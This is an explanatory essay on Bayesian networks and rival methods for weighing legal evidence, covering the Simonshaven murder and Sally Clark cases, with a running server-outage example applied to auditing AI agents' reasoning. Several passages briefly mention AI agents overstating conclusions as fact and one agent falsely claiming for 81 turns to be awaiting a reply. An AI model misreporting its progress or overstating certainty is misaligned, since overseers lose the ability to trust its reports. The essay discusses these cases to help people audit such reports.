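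The numbers are invented. Before looking at the reports, the engineer gives a probability of 0.2 that the change was the cause. If it was, the sensor would register a failure minutes later with probability 0.8. If it was not, only a coincidence or a faulty clock could produce that reading, and she gives it a probability of 0.1. Each report repeats the sensor's state correctly 95% of the time. A report can therefore give the incriminating time either because the sensor registered it and the report copied it correctly, or because the sensor did not register it and the report got it wrong.

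Suppose first that she overlooks the shared sensor and treats the reports as independent. For a single report:

P(R | C) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

P(R | not C) = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14

likelihood ratio of one report = 0.77 / 0.14 = 5.5

She then multiplies the two ratios and applies Bayes' rule:

combined likelihood ratio = 5.5 × 5.5 = 30.25

prior odds = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25

posterior odds = 0.25 × 30.25 = 7.56

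posterior probability = 7.56 / 8.56 = 0.88

The mistake is that this calculation gives each report its own sensor. In the network there is only one sensor, and both reports depend on it:

P(C, S, R₁, R₂) = P(C) × P(S | C) × P(R₁ | S) × P(R₂ | S)

Either the sensor registered the incriminating time and both reports copied it correctly, or it did not and both made the same error:

P(R₁, R₂ | C) = 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.7225

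P(R₁, R₂ | not C) = 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0925

combined likelihood ratio = 0.7225 / 0.0925 = 7.81

posterior odds = 0.25 × 7.81 = 1.95

posterior probability = 1.95 / 2.95 = 0.66

So the engineer should be about 66% confident that the change caused the outage, not 88%. One report alone would have taken her to 58%, so the second added only eight percentage points. Further reports of the same sensor reading could never take her past 67%, the probability she would reach by reading the sensor herself (a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1, or 8). But if she counted five agreeing reports as independent, she would reach 99.9%. An agent that repeats one reading in its notes, its summary and its final answer can give a reader the same false confidence.

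Dependence can also be partial. In an example from Fenton and Neil, a DNA match has a likelihood ratio of 100 and an eyewitness identification has one of 5, so their combined ratio is 500 if they are independent. If the eyewitness had heard about the match beforehand, an identification is more likely whether or not the defendant was there, and the combined ratio falls to 300 with the numbers Fenton and Neil assume. If the witness knows about the match and still doesn't recognize the defendant, this counts more heavily in the defendant's favour, and the combined ratio is about 14, compared with 56 if the witness hadn't heard about it.

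The formula for these cases needs only the tables. It stops working when the evidence bears on the hypothesis through other uncertain facts, such as whether the police collected a sample properly. A simple product of ratios is then not enough, and someone has to build the network and calculate the result with software.

A network also makes the modeller specify which conclusion a piece of evidence supports. Fenton and Neil describe a simplified version of a real rape case in which investigators found a tiny trace of DNA on the complainant's clothing. It matched the defendant, as it would about one person in 100. Nobody disputed that the two had been together, so the DNA could have got there innocently. The match has a likelihood ratio of 100 for the claim that the DNA was his, but only 4.8 for the claim that he raped her, which raises a prior of 50% to 83%. The small size of the trace is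 also evidence. Fenton and Neil assume that, if the DNA was his, there was a 10% chance of finding so little if he had raped her and an 80% chance if he had not. Adding these figures to the network lowers the probability that he raped her to 38%, so the DNA evidence as a whole slightly favours the defence. The lawyers on both sides, the judge and the jury had taken it as strong evidence for the prosecution. Other assumptions would give a different result, but anyone who disagrees can see which two numbers to dispute.

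### Building from standard patterns

Every case needs its own network, and modellers who start from scratch tend to produce very different ones. In *A General Structure for Legal Arguments About Evidence Using Bayesian Networks*, Fenton, Neil and Lagnado (2012) proposed building networks from idioms, small patterns that recur in many cases.

They use the evidence accuracy idiom most often. An item of evidence has two parents, the fact it reports and the accuracy of its source. In one table of this kind, a credible witness is 99 times more likely to say something if it is true than if it is false, while the word of a witness who isn't credible has a likelihood ratio of 1. A little doubt about credibility makes a big difference. Suppose a witness has a 90% chance of being credible and, if not, is equally likely to say either thing. The likelihood ratio of the testimony is then

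(0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.941 / 0.059 = 16,

far below 99. With a 30% chance of being credible, it is less than 2.

Other idioms deal with relations between facts. A cause-consequence idiom might link the defendant's owning a gun to the gun's use in the killing, and its use to the defendant's throwing it away. The dependency idiom covers evidence that shares a source of error. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, two security cameras point at the same spot. If one films a stranger who looks like the defendant, the other probably will too, so the second recording adds little. Another idiom makes the defendant's guilt depend on motive and opportunity.

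These patterns help a modeller connect the variables but not decide which ones to include. Vlek and colleagues therefore begin with the competing stories about what happened. For each story they add a scenario node, which is a variable for whether the whole story is true, and draw arrows from it to every event in the story. If the story is true, all its events must have happened, but some may have happened even if it is false. The modeller then expands each event into more detail where there is evidence for it.

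Goodwin found that Wigmore charts have trouble with complete rival stories, and this design addresses that problem. In the story about the outage, for example, a failing network switch broke the checkout and delayed the sensor's readings. Suppose this story has a prior probability of 0.1, and that the failing switch and the delayed readings each have a probability of 0.05 if the story is false. The probability that the readings were late is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 15%. If the engineer finds errors in the switch's log that prove it was failing, the probability of the story rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69%. The probability that the readings were late rises to 71%, although she hasn't examined the sensor. Vlek and colleagues call this the transfer of evidential support. They hope the design will also help to keep a good story from being believed over a true one, because even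 a coherent story needs a high enough prior and enough evidence.

Putting rival stories into one network is awkward because the diagram alone allows both to be true. Fenton's group adds an artificial variable to rule this out. *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging* (Neil, Fenton and colleagues, 2019) describes another approach, which is to build a separate model for each argument and then compare or average them.

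### The Simonshaven murder

In 2011 somebody killed a woman who was walking with her husband in a quiet recreational area near the Dutch village of Simonshaven. A Rotterdam court convicted the husband. For his appeal, the defence produced evidence about similar killings in the area by another man. *Events and identity in probabilistic models of legal evidence* lists networks for several whole cases, among them Sacco and Vanzetti, the Dutch Anjum murders and a recent supermarket robbery. The Simonshaven network is especially useful here because its makers recorded how they built it and where they thought it was weak.

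*The Simonshaven murder case modelled as a Bayesian network* (2019), a blog post about the project, explains that teams testing different methods received the evidence at a workshop in Cambridge in September 2016, while the appeal was still pending. The Bayesian team, made up of Fenton, Neil, Lagnado and the engineer Barbaros Yet, wanted to find out whether a small group could quickly build a useful network from idioms. Each member first drafted a network alone, which took between half an hour and three hours. The drafts had similar variables and arrows and differed mainly in their level of detail. The group then spent two hours merging them and revised the result twice the next day. The work took the four of them about 24 to 26 hours in total.

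One part of the network covers the prosecution's case, with variables for motive, physical capability, the husband's movements and a gun. The other covers the defence's account, in which a man in the bushes killed her. The husband's credibility links the two. He might have given unreliable statements because he had a criminal background, because he was guilty, or because an attacker had left him injured and confused. For the prior, the team assumed that he was no more likely to be the killer than anyone else in the woods at the time, which came to just over 1%. They then entered the evidence in stages:

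| Evidence added | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Motive and physical capability | 21% |
| Associates said he owned that type of gun, and a witness saw a car at a pump station where he might have thrown it away | 53% |
| Forensic evidence about the gun | 93% |
| A witness saw the couple making love on a car when he said they were walking | 96% |
| Police handled the scene badly and failed to find a man in the bushes | 80% |
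| Evidence pointed to the other suspect, and the husband said a man in the bushes killed her | 46% |
| The other suspect did not fit the husband's description of the man | 74% |

Entering the evidence in a different order would change the intermediate figures but not the final one. A reader can use such a table to find judgements worth challenging. For example, going from 1% to 21% multiplies the odds of guilt more than twentyfold, which seems a lot for evidence that he had a motive and was strong enough. Part of the evidence for his strength was that people had seen him carry heavy car parts, and the defence argued that the parts were not all that heavy. A judge who relied on a general impression of the case might never notice how much this point affected the conclusion.

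The team then tested how much the result depended on their inputs. They varied the network's 99 independent probabilities one at a time to see whether any value would raise the probability of guilt above 95%, their stand-in for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Only seven could, and three of these had to be set to certainty, for example by assuming that the forensic evidence could not be wrong. Two could raise the probability of guilt above 99%. The team concluded that the model was reasonably robust.

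That conclusion is too generous. Changing one number at a time reveals little about what happens if several are somewhat wrong in the same direction, and the test looked only for changes that would push the probability of guilt above a threshold. The result was much less stable downwards, with the probability falling from 74% to about 18% if the forensic evidence was not credible. The number of people in the woods also mattered a great deal. If the team entered it as ten, the probability of guilt rose to just over 95%, so a verdict could depend on how many people were there that day. The team acknowledged that a method they developed later would probably have produced a lower figure than their model did.

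None of these tests checked the arrows or the choice of variables either. To keep the diagram readable, the team left out the evidence they thought added least. They also ran out of time for other points, such as testimony that the couple had been getting on better in the weeks before the killing. A single credibility variable had to cover both honesty and accuracy, although the witness who reported seeing the couple on the car may have been honest but too far away to see. Fenton and colleagues list these weaknesses themselves. The exercise shows that four experienced modellers with a kit of standard patterns can put a complicated case into a network in a few days, but nobody knows the right answer, so it cannot show that 74% was correct.

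### Where the numbers come from

Hardly any of the 99 probabilities came from data. Critics often treat this as a fatal flaw. Advocates reply that existing practice is no better, since anyone who reaches a verdict has to decide how far to trust each witness and how unlikely a coincidence would be. Fenton and colleagues argue that a network merely puts these hidden judgements in writing, where other people can test and dispute them. In *Bayesianism*, Fenton and Lagnado give similar replies to the complaints that a single event has no probability and that Bayesian methods work only with statistical evidence.

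Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026) develop this reply in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, responding to Mackor, who had stressed that courts usually lack statistics for the prior odds. They hold that a probability is always a person's degree of belief, given what that person knows. A judge can put a number on that belief by comparison, calling a hypothesis 10% likely if it seems as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls and 90 white ones. The belief still has to fit the facts. If police stop a suspect with no alibi 500 metres from a burglary shortly afterwards, a judge might reasonably set the prior at 1 in 100. If the suspect was found only through a search of a national DNA database, the prior should be far lower.

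They add that statistics don't remove the need for judgement. For example, if local residents commit 80% of the burglaries in a district, a judge still has to decide whether that figure applies to a suspect whom the police caught at a railway station. This is a fair point, but a statistic leaves less to judgement. Two judges who argue about whether it applies at least have the same figure in front of them, and they might start a long way apart if each consulted their own beliefs instead.

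When judges disagree about the prior, Bozza and colleagues recommend trying a range of priors. If the verdict stays the same across the range, the disagreement doesn't matter. They say that strong forensic evidence can "wash out" the prior, so that odds of 1 to 2, 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 1,000,000 all lead to the same conclusion. The evidence has to be extremely strong, though. With a likelihood ratio of one million, the first two priors lead to near certainty, but the third gives a probability of only 50%. A DNA match can be stronger than that, but most testimony, and most of what an AI agent cites, is far weaker.

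The outage network shows what the method can do with ordinary evidence. The engineer changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were:

| Input changed | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the change was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 66% |
| Prior of 0.05 instead of 0.2 | 7.8 | 29% |
| Prior of 0.5 instead of 0.2 | 7.8 | 89% |
| Reports correct 80% of the time instead of 95% | 5.2 | 57% |
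| Reports correct 99% of the time instead of 95% | 8.0 | 67% |
| Sensor reading has a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.1 if the change was not the cause | 2.7 | 40% |

The result still depends on the prior after the evidence is included, so two engineers with different experience of configuration changes could read the same reports and reasonably disagree. But the table shows which numbers are worth investigating. Checking how accurately the reports copy the sensor would waste time, because even a large change in that number moves the result by less than ten points. The engineers would learn more by finding out how often configuration changes have caused outages at this shop, and how often an outage with some other cause happened to begin within minutes of a change. The second frequency corresponds to the unstated belief on the chart that such timing is rarely a coincidence. The shop's records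 of past outages and changes may be enough to estimate both.

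## Objections to calculating whole cases, and the double-check proposal

The sceptics object to whole-case analysis, a Bayesian calculation that covers all the main evidence and the final question of guilt. They start from the fact that a criminal court can rarely look up frequencies the way the engineer can look up how often configuration changes have caused outages at her company. Meester, a mathematician who advises courts, uses Bayesian reasoning in his own casework and is willing to calculate the strength of a DNA match, but he thinks that a full calculation of a legal case stretches probability theory much too far.

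### Numbers without data

Prakken and Meester (2017) argue in *Bayesiaanse analyses van complexe strafzaken door deskundigen* that a probability has to come from statistics, an expert in the relevant field or common sense, and that for much of the evidence in a trial only common sense is available. Everyone senses that it matters if a man runs away when the police arrive, but there are no reliable figures on how often innocent people do so. Prakken and Meester add that a calculation is only as good as its inputs, so the result of a whole-case analysis is also mostly common sense, in a mathematical form that makes it look objective.

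Statistics don't always help either. A climate physicist analysed a series of fires in the Dutch village of Oosterland for the prosecution, using arson figures from Japan and Britain. Only an expert on arson can tell whether those figures apply to a Dutch village. People who build Bayesian networks for medical diagnosis leave such estimates to doctors, but no single expert knows about everything that comes up in a criminal case.

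Meester makes a similar complaint about Dahlman, who analysed the Simonshaven murder and estimated that one bundle of evidence was five times more likely if the husband was guilty. "Why 5? Why not 25? Why not 2?" Meester asks. Suppose the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 1,000 and there are four independent pieces of evidence. The probability of guilt is 1.6% if each piece has a likelihood ratio of 2, 38% if each has a ratio of 5, and 99.7% if each has a ratio of 25. Someone who already believes that the defendant is guilty might make four errors of that size in the same direction, though this is unlikely to happen by chance.

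The prior can matter just as much. Dahlman concluded that the evidence fell short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, but Prakken, Bex and Mackor (2020) observe in *Editors' Review and Introduction* that his result might well have crossed his own threshold if he had set the prior by a method he had helped Fenton's group develop.

Invented numbers can also contradict one another. Suppose an analyst puts the probability that a witness is lying at 0.2 overall, but at 0.8 if the witness knows the defendant and 0.5 if not. These numbers are inconsistent, because the overall probability must lie between 0.5 and 0.8. Meester concedes that a network at least gives the analyst a well-defined mathematical model, so the risk of contradiction is greater for people who multiply likelihood ratios by hand.

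He has a deeper worry about how probabilities represent ignorance. If two people were in a car when it crashed and nothing indicates who was driving, one may have little belief that the first person drove and equally little that the second did. But probabilities have to add up to one, so a calculation needs something like 50% for each, the same figure it could give if plenty of evidence pointed both ways. Prakken and Meester add that every posterior probability depends on the evidence considered. If the police never looked for anything that might clear the suspect, a judge could reasonably acquit despite a high calculated probability of guilt. Likewise, someone checking an AI agent's conclusion could reasonably reject it despite a high calculated probability if the agent searched only for support for its first idea.

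Mackor replies, as Fenton's group does, that judges have to estimate probabilities anyway. She adds that a number makes "very probable" mean the same thing to every judge, and a judge who is unsure can give a range, such as a likelihood ratio between 10 and 100. Another option is to keep the formal structure without the numbers. Verheij (2019), in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities*, ranks possible combinations of events and evidence in an order that can, but need not, represent probabilities.

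Mackor's reply is a good answer to the claim that a vague word is better than a rough number, but it doesn't justify relying on a single figure such as the 74% that Fenton's group calculated for Simonshaven. If reasonable inputs can lead to anything between 20% and 98%, the calculation shows that the case is unsettled.

### The modeller's choices

Even with perfect numbers, someone would still have to choose the hypotheses, the evidence and the dependencies. The second objection is that competent people choose differently and their choices change the result, so a court learns as much about the modeller as about the case. Meester reports that Dahlman's unpublished network for Simonshaven was very different from the one Fenton's group drew.

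The Oosterland fires case shows how a missed dependency can inflate a result. The physicist judged that the friendship between the two suspects was 200 times more likely if both were serial arsonists than if neither was. But he had already counted as evidence that the police suspected one of them of earlier fires and that a court had convicted the other of later ones. Two people with that much in common are more likely to be friends even if they had nothing to do with the fires in question, so the friendship is weaker evidence than he assumed.

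An analyst can also manipulate the result by choosing which evidence to include. In an example from Prakken and Meester, the defence points out that the suspect's diary doesn't mention the crime. This is very weak evidence of innocence, but an analyst who looks hard enough can find many such items. If twenty of them were independent, and each was 1.2 times as likely if the suspect is innocent as if he is guilty, their combined likelihood ratio would be about 38 in favour of innocence.

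The best reply comes from two of the sceptics, Prakken and Meester, who concede that most of these objections also apply to people who chart arguments or compare stories, since they too have to select evidence and decide how it connects. The objection is therefore to relying on any single analysis. A calculation differs in that it ends in a number, which a court may trust because it comes from a scientist. Prakken and Meester recommend that specialists in each kind of evidence work with experts in Bayesian methods, that they label every subjective assumption, and that at least two teams analyse the case separately. They doubt that courts could meet these conditions in practice.

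### When well-supported elements add up to doubt

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised a different difficulty in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). In a civil case, the claimant has to prove several elements, such as that the defendant was careless and that this caused the damage, and each has to be more likely than not. Suppose there are three elements, each with a probability of 0.8. If they are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. A fourth element with the same probability lowers this to 0.41, so the whole claim is probably false even though the claimant has proved every part of it. Courts don't normally rule against such a claimant. Cohen concluded that legal proof does not follow the rules of probability.

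As in the Collins case, simple multiplication assumes independence. In general,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

and the result depends heavily on how the elements are related:

| Relation between three elements with a probability of 0.8 each | Probability that all are true |
|---|---|
| All are true or all are false | 80% |
| B has a probability of 0.95 if A is true, and C has 0.95 if both are | 72% |
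| Independent | 51% |
| No two are ever false together | 40% |

Elements of a legal claim often support one another, so the true probability of the whole claim may be well above 51%. But it can't exceed the probability of the least likely element, and with enough elements the problem returns.

Defenders of probability can accept the arithmetic. If there is a 49% chance that some part of a claim is false, the claim is weak, and a court that looks only at one element at a time will miss this. The drawback is that courts would have to apply the standard of proof to the claim as a whole. Three independent elements would each need a probability of about 98.3% for the whole claim to reach 95%.

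This is not a paradox for someone checking an AI reasoning chain, because no rule makes an answer good enough once each step is probably right. The checker needs to know that the product is low. Dependence needs more care, because the three conditions in the engineer's chart all rest on the time of the first failure. They tend to be true together, which makes their joint probability higher than if they were independent, but they also tend to fail together.

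### Comparing whole stories

Suppose the three independent elements make up the prosecution's story, which has a probability of 51%. Any story that differs in exactly one element has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 13%. The prosecution's story is therefore four times as likely as each of its closest rivals, and someone who compares stories will clearly favor it, even though there is a 49% chance that part of it is false.

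Many psychologists and lawyers nevertheless recommend comparing stories. In the scenario approach, a court constructs alternative accounts of what happened and asks which best explains the evidence. *A Scenario Approach to the Simonshaven Case*, by van Koppen and Mackor, applies this method to the murder. The argument for it starts from research by the psychologists Pennington and Hastie, which suggests that people make sense of large amounts of evidence by building stories. A method that works against this habit is hard to use. A network has a further problem, because the modeller has to decide which stories to include before calculating anything, and no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a story left out. At a workshop on Simonshaven, Dahlman considered the possibility that another criminal had attacked the husband because of the husband's involvement in crime. Prakken left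 this possibility out of his own analysis as too implausible.

Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and Reasonable Doubt in the Simonshaven Case*, lists the criteria that van Koppen and Mackor use. A good scenario is complete, detailed and specific. It fits background knowledge and the known facts, holds up against objections, and makes risky predictions that turn out to be right. The husband's claim about a man in the bushes, for example, sounded far-fetched until evidence of similar killings emerged.

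The reply is that comparing stories doesn't solve the problem of the missing story, because somebody still has to think of it. Once they have, they can add it to a network, as Vlek and colleagues do with their scenario nodes. Di Bello also points out that comparing stories identifies the better of two but gives no principled way to tell when it is good enough to convict. In Simonshaven, the prosecution's story was more detailed and fitted the evidence better than the husband's. The defence could admit this and still argue that his story was plausible enough to raise a reasonable doubt. Judging that argument requires some measure of how strongly the evidence supports each story, which probabilities are meant to provide.

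Several of the criteria are also poor guides to AI output, because a language model can produce a complete, detailed and coherent explanation whether or not it is true. Risky predictions are more useful. For example, if a failing network switch caused the outage, the switch's log should contain errors, and the engineer can check it.

### Weighing arguments without probabilities

Some sceptics reject numbers but want a more rigorous method than comparing stories. Prakken (2013), in *Strafrechtelijk bewijzen*, argues that the Bayesian method rests on philosophical assumptions and doesn't follow from the axioms of probability alone, so a judge who reasons in another way isn't necessarily illogical. He has helped develop an alternative, the argumentation approach, which descends from the Wigmore chart and adds precise rules for working out which conclusions still hold when arguments conflict.

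Prakken (2020), in *An Argumentation-Based Analysis of the Simonshaven Case*, distinguishes three ways to attack an argument. In the outage case, someone could undermine a premise by showing that the deployment log has no entry for 14:02. They could rebut the conclusion with evidence that something else caused the outage. Or they could undercut the step between the two by showing that a generalization has an exception here. Suppose there are four arguments about the outage:

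| | Argument | Defeats |
|---|---|---|
| A | The first failure came just after the change, so the change caused the outage | None |
| B | A colleague noticed last week that the sensor's clock was fast, so its reading doesn't show when the failures began | A |
| C | The maintenance record has an entry for correcting the clock before the outage, so the clock was right | B and D |
| D | The technician says she never got to that sensor, so nobody corrected the clock | C |

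The engineer accepts an argument exactly when she has rejected everything that defeats it, and rejects it exactly when she has accepted something that defeats it. Without D, nothing defeats C, so she accepts C, rejects B and accepts A. If D is added and she has no reason to trust either the record or the technician over the other, the rule allows two solutions. She can accept C and A, or D and B. Prakken calls an argument justified if it is accepted in every solution, overruled if it is rejected in every one, and defensible if it is accepted in only some. A is therefore defensible, and the engineer knows that she has to find out whether anyone corrected the clock.

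In Prakken's analysis of Simonshaven, the argument for the husband's guilt was also only defensible, so it did not justify a conviction, though the appeal court had convicted him. To convict him on Prakken's chart, a judge would have to decide three issues: whether the case for the other man as a plausible attacker was strong enough, whether the police had properly looked for traces of another attacker, and whether the husband's behaviour afterwards made sense if the other man was the killer. Such a list can be more useful than a figure of 74% to somebody deciding what to investigate.

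The method has trouble with the strength of arguments, as Wigmore's did. Prakken admits that his preferences between arguments rest largely on intuition, and that other analysts would probably chart the case differently. Because an argument either defeats another or doesn't, a minor issue can change the outcome, although he shows how to drop one weak reason and keep the rest of an argument. Di Bello thinks the resulting standard of proof may be too strict, since there will nearly always be some consistent way to reject the argument for guilt. Counting only the plausible ways to reject it would help, but then someone has to explain what makes a way plausible.

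The approach carries a particular danger when applied to AI agents, because it normally accepts testimony as true unless there is evidence that the witness is lying or mistaken. One agent claimed for 81 turns to be waiting for a colleague's reply. An auditor following this rule would have believed it unless they had checked who received the message. It is safer to trace an AI agent's report to its source before accepting it.

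### Calculating after the judgement

Mackor's compromise starts from a dilemma about who should analyze a whole case. Judges know the case but aren't trained to build networks. An outside expert would need to understand every kind of evidence, and would in effect take over the judge's role by selecting and weighing it. She thinks Dutch courts were right to reject such analyses by experts, but that this is no reason for judges to avoid the method themselves.

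Mackor proposes that judges first reach a provisional view in the ordinary way, then draw a network together in chambers with help from the court's forensic adviser. While drawing, they work through a checklist of critical questions, such as whether two witnesses talked to each other before giving their statements, or whether a DNA report concerns whose DNA it is or how it got there. They can stop at the diagram or add numbers and try a range of values. If the result differs markedly from their provisional view, they check both for mistakes. Mackor values the drawing and discussion more than the final figure, and she says there is no single correct network, only one that its makers can explain and defend.

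A much quicker version is called "Bayes on a beer mat". Marjan Sjerps, a statistician at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, told Mackor that after deliberating, judges could estimate very roughly the combined weight of the most important evidence and see whether their decision looks reasonable. In the outage example, the engineer's prior odds of 1 to 4 and the sensor reading's likelihood ratio of 8 give a 67% probability that the change caused the outage, but the agent stated this as fact. To be 95% sure, the engineer would need odds of 19 to 1, and so a likelihood ratio of 76. Even if she had started at 50%, she would need a ratio of 19. Nothing the agent cited comes close, so she should look again before closing the investigation.

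The objection about invented numbers applies only partly to a double check. In this example, the prior of 1 to 4 is a guess, but the mismatch remains for any prior up to 50%. The figure also doesn't replace her judgement, so a poor estimate will usually waste some of her time rather than lead her to the wrong answer. The check is less helpful when reasonable inputs lead to different verdicts. A judge who has already decided to convict can then raise a likelihood ratio from 10 to 50, get the expected result and feel reassured. Writing down the numbers before calculating would make this harder, and asking somebody who doesn't know the provisional verdict to estimate them would be better still.

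The problem of the modeller's choices is harder to solve. If the judges make the choices, nobody has taken over their role, which answers the constitutional objection. But they will probably leave out of the network whatever they overlooked in their discussion. These omissions affect how strongly a mismatch between the network and the provisional judgement indicates an error. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of provisional judgements are wrong, and that the network disagrees with 60% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones. A mismatch then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability of an error from 10% to 18%, while agreement lowers it to 6%. If shared blind spots mean that the network disagrees with only 30% of the wrong judgements, the probability stays at 10% whether or not there is a mismatch. If a better network disagreed with 60% of the wrong judgements but only 5%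 of the right ones, a mismatch would raise the probability of an error to 57%.

The checklist is useful here because its questions come from outside the judges' own discussion. The forensic adviser can help for the same reason, though Mackor warns that the adviser might influence the decision too much. She leaves open whether judges have the time and skill to build sound networks.

The judges could also leave the numbers out of the network. It would then serve much the same purpose as a chart, and the complaint about false precision would no longer apply. Meester and Stevens (2025) come close to this position in *Redeneren onder onzekerheid in strafzaken*, which teaches lawyers Bayesian reasoning without formulas because, in their experience, a figure such as "90% sure that the witness is truthful" seldom means much. But the engineer could not have learned from a diagram alone that her evidence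 supports 67% and not 95%.

An auditor of AI reasoning has more freedom than a judge. No constitutional principle stops a company from giving the network to a second person, or from having two people work separately, as Prakken and Meester recommend. But the auditor starts with a judgement already on the page. If they take the hypotheses and evidence from the agent's explanation, the agent has already made the modeller's choices, and the network will probably agree with its conclusion. They would do better to read the question and the main records first, write down a provisional answer and at least one rival explanation, and only then read the agent's reasoning. A full network is not feasible for a run with hundreds of steps, but a beer-mat calculation for the final conclusion takes a few minutes, and a large mismatch is a good reason to chart that part of the argument in detail.

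## Sally Clark and R v Adams: probability in English courts

The Dutch debate is mostly about reports that analysts write for judges. In England, juries decide serious criminal cases, and jurors at two trials in the 1990s were given probabilities directly. At Sally Clark's trial for murder, a doctor gave the jury one very small probability and nothing to compare it with. At Denis Adams's trial for rape, the defence wanted jurors to use Bayes' rule to combine all the evidence.

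### The figure of 1 in 73 million

Clark, a solicitor in Cheshire, lost two baby sons. Christopher died in December 1996 at 11 weeks and Harry in January 1998 at 8 weeks. According to *Clark, R v* (2003), the Court of Appeal judgment explaining why she went free, Clark was alone with each baby when he was found lifeless. The pathologist Alan Williams carried out both post-mortems. He first attributed Christopher's death to a chest infection. After deciding that someone had shaken Harry to death, he reconsidered Christopher's death and found signs of smothering.

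The doctors at the trial in 1999 disagreed about nearly every finding. Even two of the prosecution's experts would have recorded the cause of both deaths as "unascertained". Another prosecution witness, the paediatrician Roy Meadow, thought that neither death was natural. Prosecution counsel asked him about a large government-funded study of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death), the label doctors use when a baby dies suddenly and a thorough investigation finds no cause. The study put the rate at 1 in 8,543 for families like the Clarks, with no smoker, a wage earner and a mother over 26. To get the chance of two such deaths, Meadow squared it:

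1/8,543 × 1/8,543 = 1/72,982,849, or about 1 in 73 million.

He said that, with some 700,000 births a year, this would happen by chance about once a century. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National four years running and winning every time.

The jury had a table from the study but not the text around it, which warned that the figures left out other factors that might run in families. Professor Berry, who had helped edit the study and testified for the defence, told the jury that squaring the rate was an illegitimate simplification. The judge said "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics". The jury convicted Clark of both murders by ten votes to two.

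Clark's first appeal failed in October 2000. The judges accepted that the figure did not help decide whether the deaths were natural. But they thought the precise number hardly mattered to the prosecution's broad point that repeated SIDS deaths are very rare, and they considered the rest of the evidence against her overwhelming.

### What was wrong with it

A year later the Royal Statistical Society (2001) publicly criticized the calculation. Like the multiplication in the Collins case, it assumes independence. The Society thought this very doubtful because unknown genetic or environmental factors might put some families at higher risk. The case against the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk included a similar multiplication.

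Correcting for dependence still leaves a very small probability. If one SIDS death makes another four times as likely, 1 in 73 million becomes 1 in 18 million, and a tenfold increase gives 1 in 7 million. A jury would probably have found these figures just as damning.

The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) also pointed out that Meadow got "once a century" by wrongly applying a rate for low-risk families to all the births in the country. The study's rate for the whole population was 1 in 1,300. Squaring that gives 1 in 1.7 million, so by Meadow's method two SIDS deaths in a family would happen about every two and a half years.

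The worst mistake was one of interpretation. Some newspapers reported 1 in 73 million as the probability that the deaths were accidental, which is the prosecutor's fallacy. Imagine 73 million families like the Clarks, each with two babies. If Meadow's figure is right, about one of them will lose both babies to SIDS. Suppose that in one other family the mother kills both. Someone who hears only that a family has lost two babies should then put the probability of SIDS at one half. In general, if SIDS and murder are the only possible causes,

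P(two SIDS deaths | two deaths) = P(two SIDS deaths) / [P(two SIDS deaths) + P(two murders)].

If double murder is ten times rarer than double SIDS, the probability that the deaths were natural is 10/11. If it is ten times more common, the probability is 1/11. The chance of two SIDS deaths is 1 in 73 million in both cases, so the jury could not use that figure to judge whether the deaths were natural without an estimate of how often mothers kill two babies, which nobody gave at the trial.

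People disagree about whether Meadow himself committed the fallacy. The Open University's *Expert evidence and forensic science in the courtroom* says he did. The judges in 2000 cleared him of misusing the figure, but said he had not helped to explain how little it meant. Under cross-examination he gave 1 in 73 million as "the chance of the children dying naturally in these circumstances". Jurors could easily have taken that as the probability that Clark was innocent.

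An AI agent could make both mistakes. Suppose it finds that two servers failed in the same minute, multiplies their failure rates to get one in a billion, and concludes that an attacker was responsible. But the servers may share a power supply, and the agent hasn't estimated how often attackers take down two servers in the same minute.

### Comparing two murders with two SIDS deaths

The mathematician Ray Hill, who campaigned for Clark's release, tried to make the missing comparison. *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* (Sesardic 2007) quotes his estimates that about 1 baby in 21,700 is a victim of homicide and that, if a parent has killed one baby, the chance that the next is also a victim is 0.0078. Multiplying them gives a chance of two murders of about 1 in 2.8 million. These figures cover all kinds of families, so they should be compared with the general SIDS rate of 1 in 1,300. If a second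 SIDS death is four times as likely after a first, the chance of two is 1 in 422,500. Two SIDS deaths are then 6.6 times as likely as two murders, and the probability of murder before considering the medical evidence is 13%.

The statistician Philip Dawid suggested that the medical evidence against Clark was five times as likely if she had murdered the babies as if they had died of SIDS. Dividing 6.6 by 5 leaves odds of 1.3 to 1 in favour of SIDS, and a 43% probability of murder, on which no jury should convict.

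Sesardic, a philosopher, thinks the statisticians made worse mistakes than Meadow did. He starts with whether the deaths were independent, which he considers a question for paediatricians, not statisticians. Parents who have lost one baby are likely to take extreme care of the next, which could make a second death less likely. Several experts on SIDS had concluded that the risk to later children was no higher than usual, and in 2001 the American Academy of Pediatrics judged an increase unlikely. Meadow may therefore have squared the rate because he had reason to think the deaths were independent.

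He next disputes Dawid's murder rate of 1 in 92,000. Dawid based it on seven infant homicides in 1997, but this left out 17 deaths that officials had not yet classified, and police figures average about 30 infant homicides a year. Some murders are also recorded as SIDS, because an autopsy can't tell a SIDS death from suffocation with a soft object. Levene and Bacon, in *Sudden unexpected death and covert homicide in infancy*, estimate that covert homicide accounts for about 10% of sudden unexpected infant deaths, though they say it is impossible to be certain. SIDS is so much more common than recorded homicide that reclassifying a tenth of SIDS cases as homicides more than doubles the murder rate.

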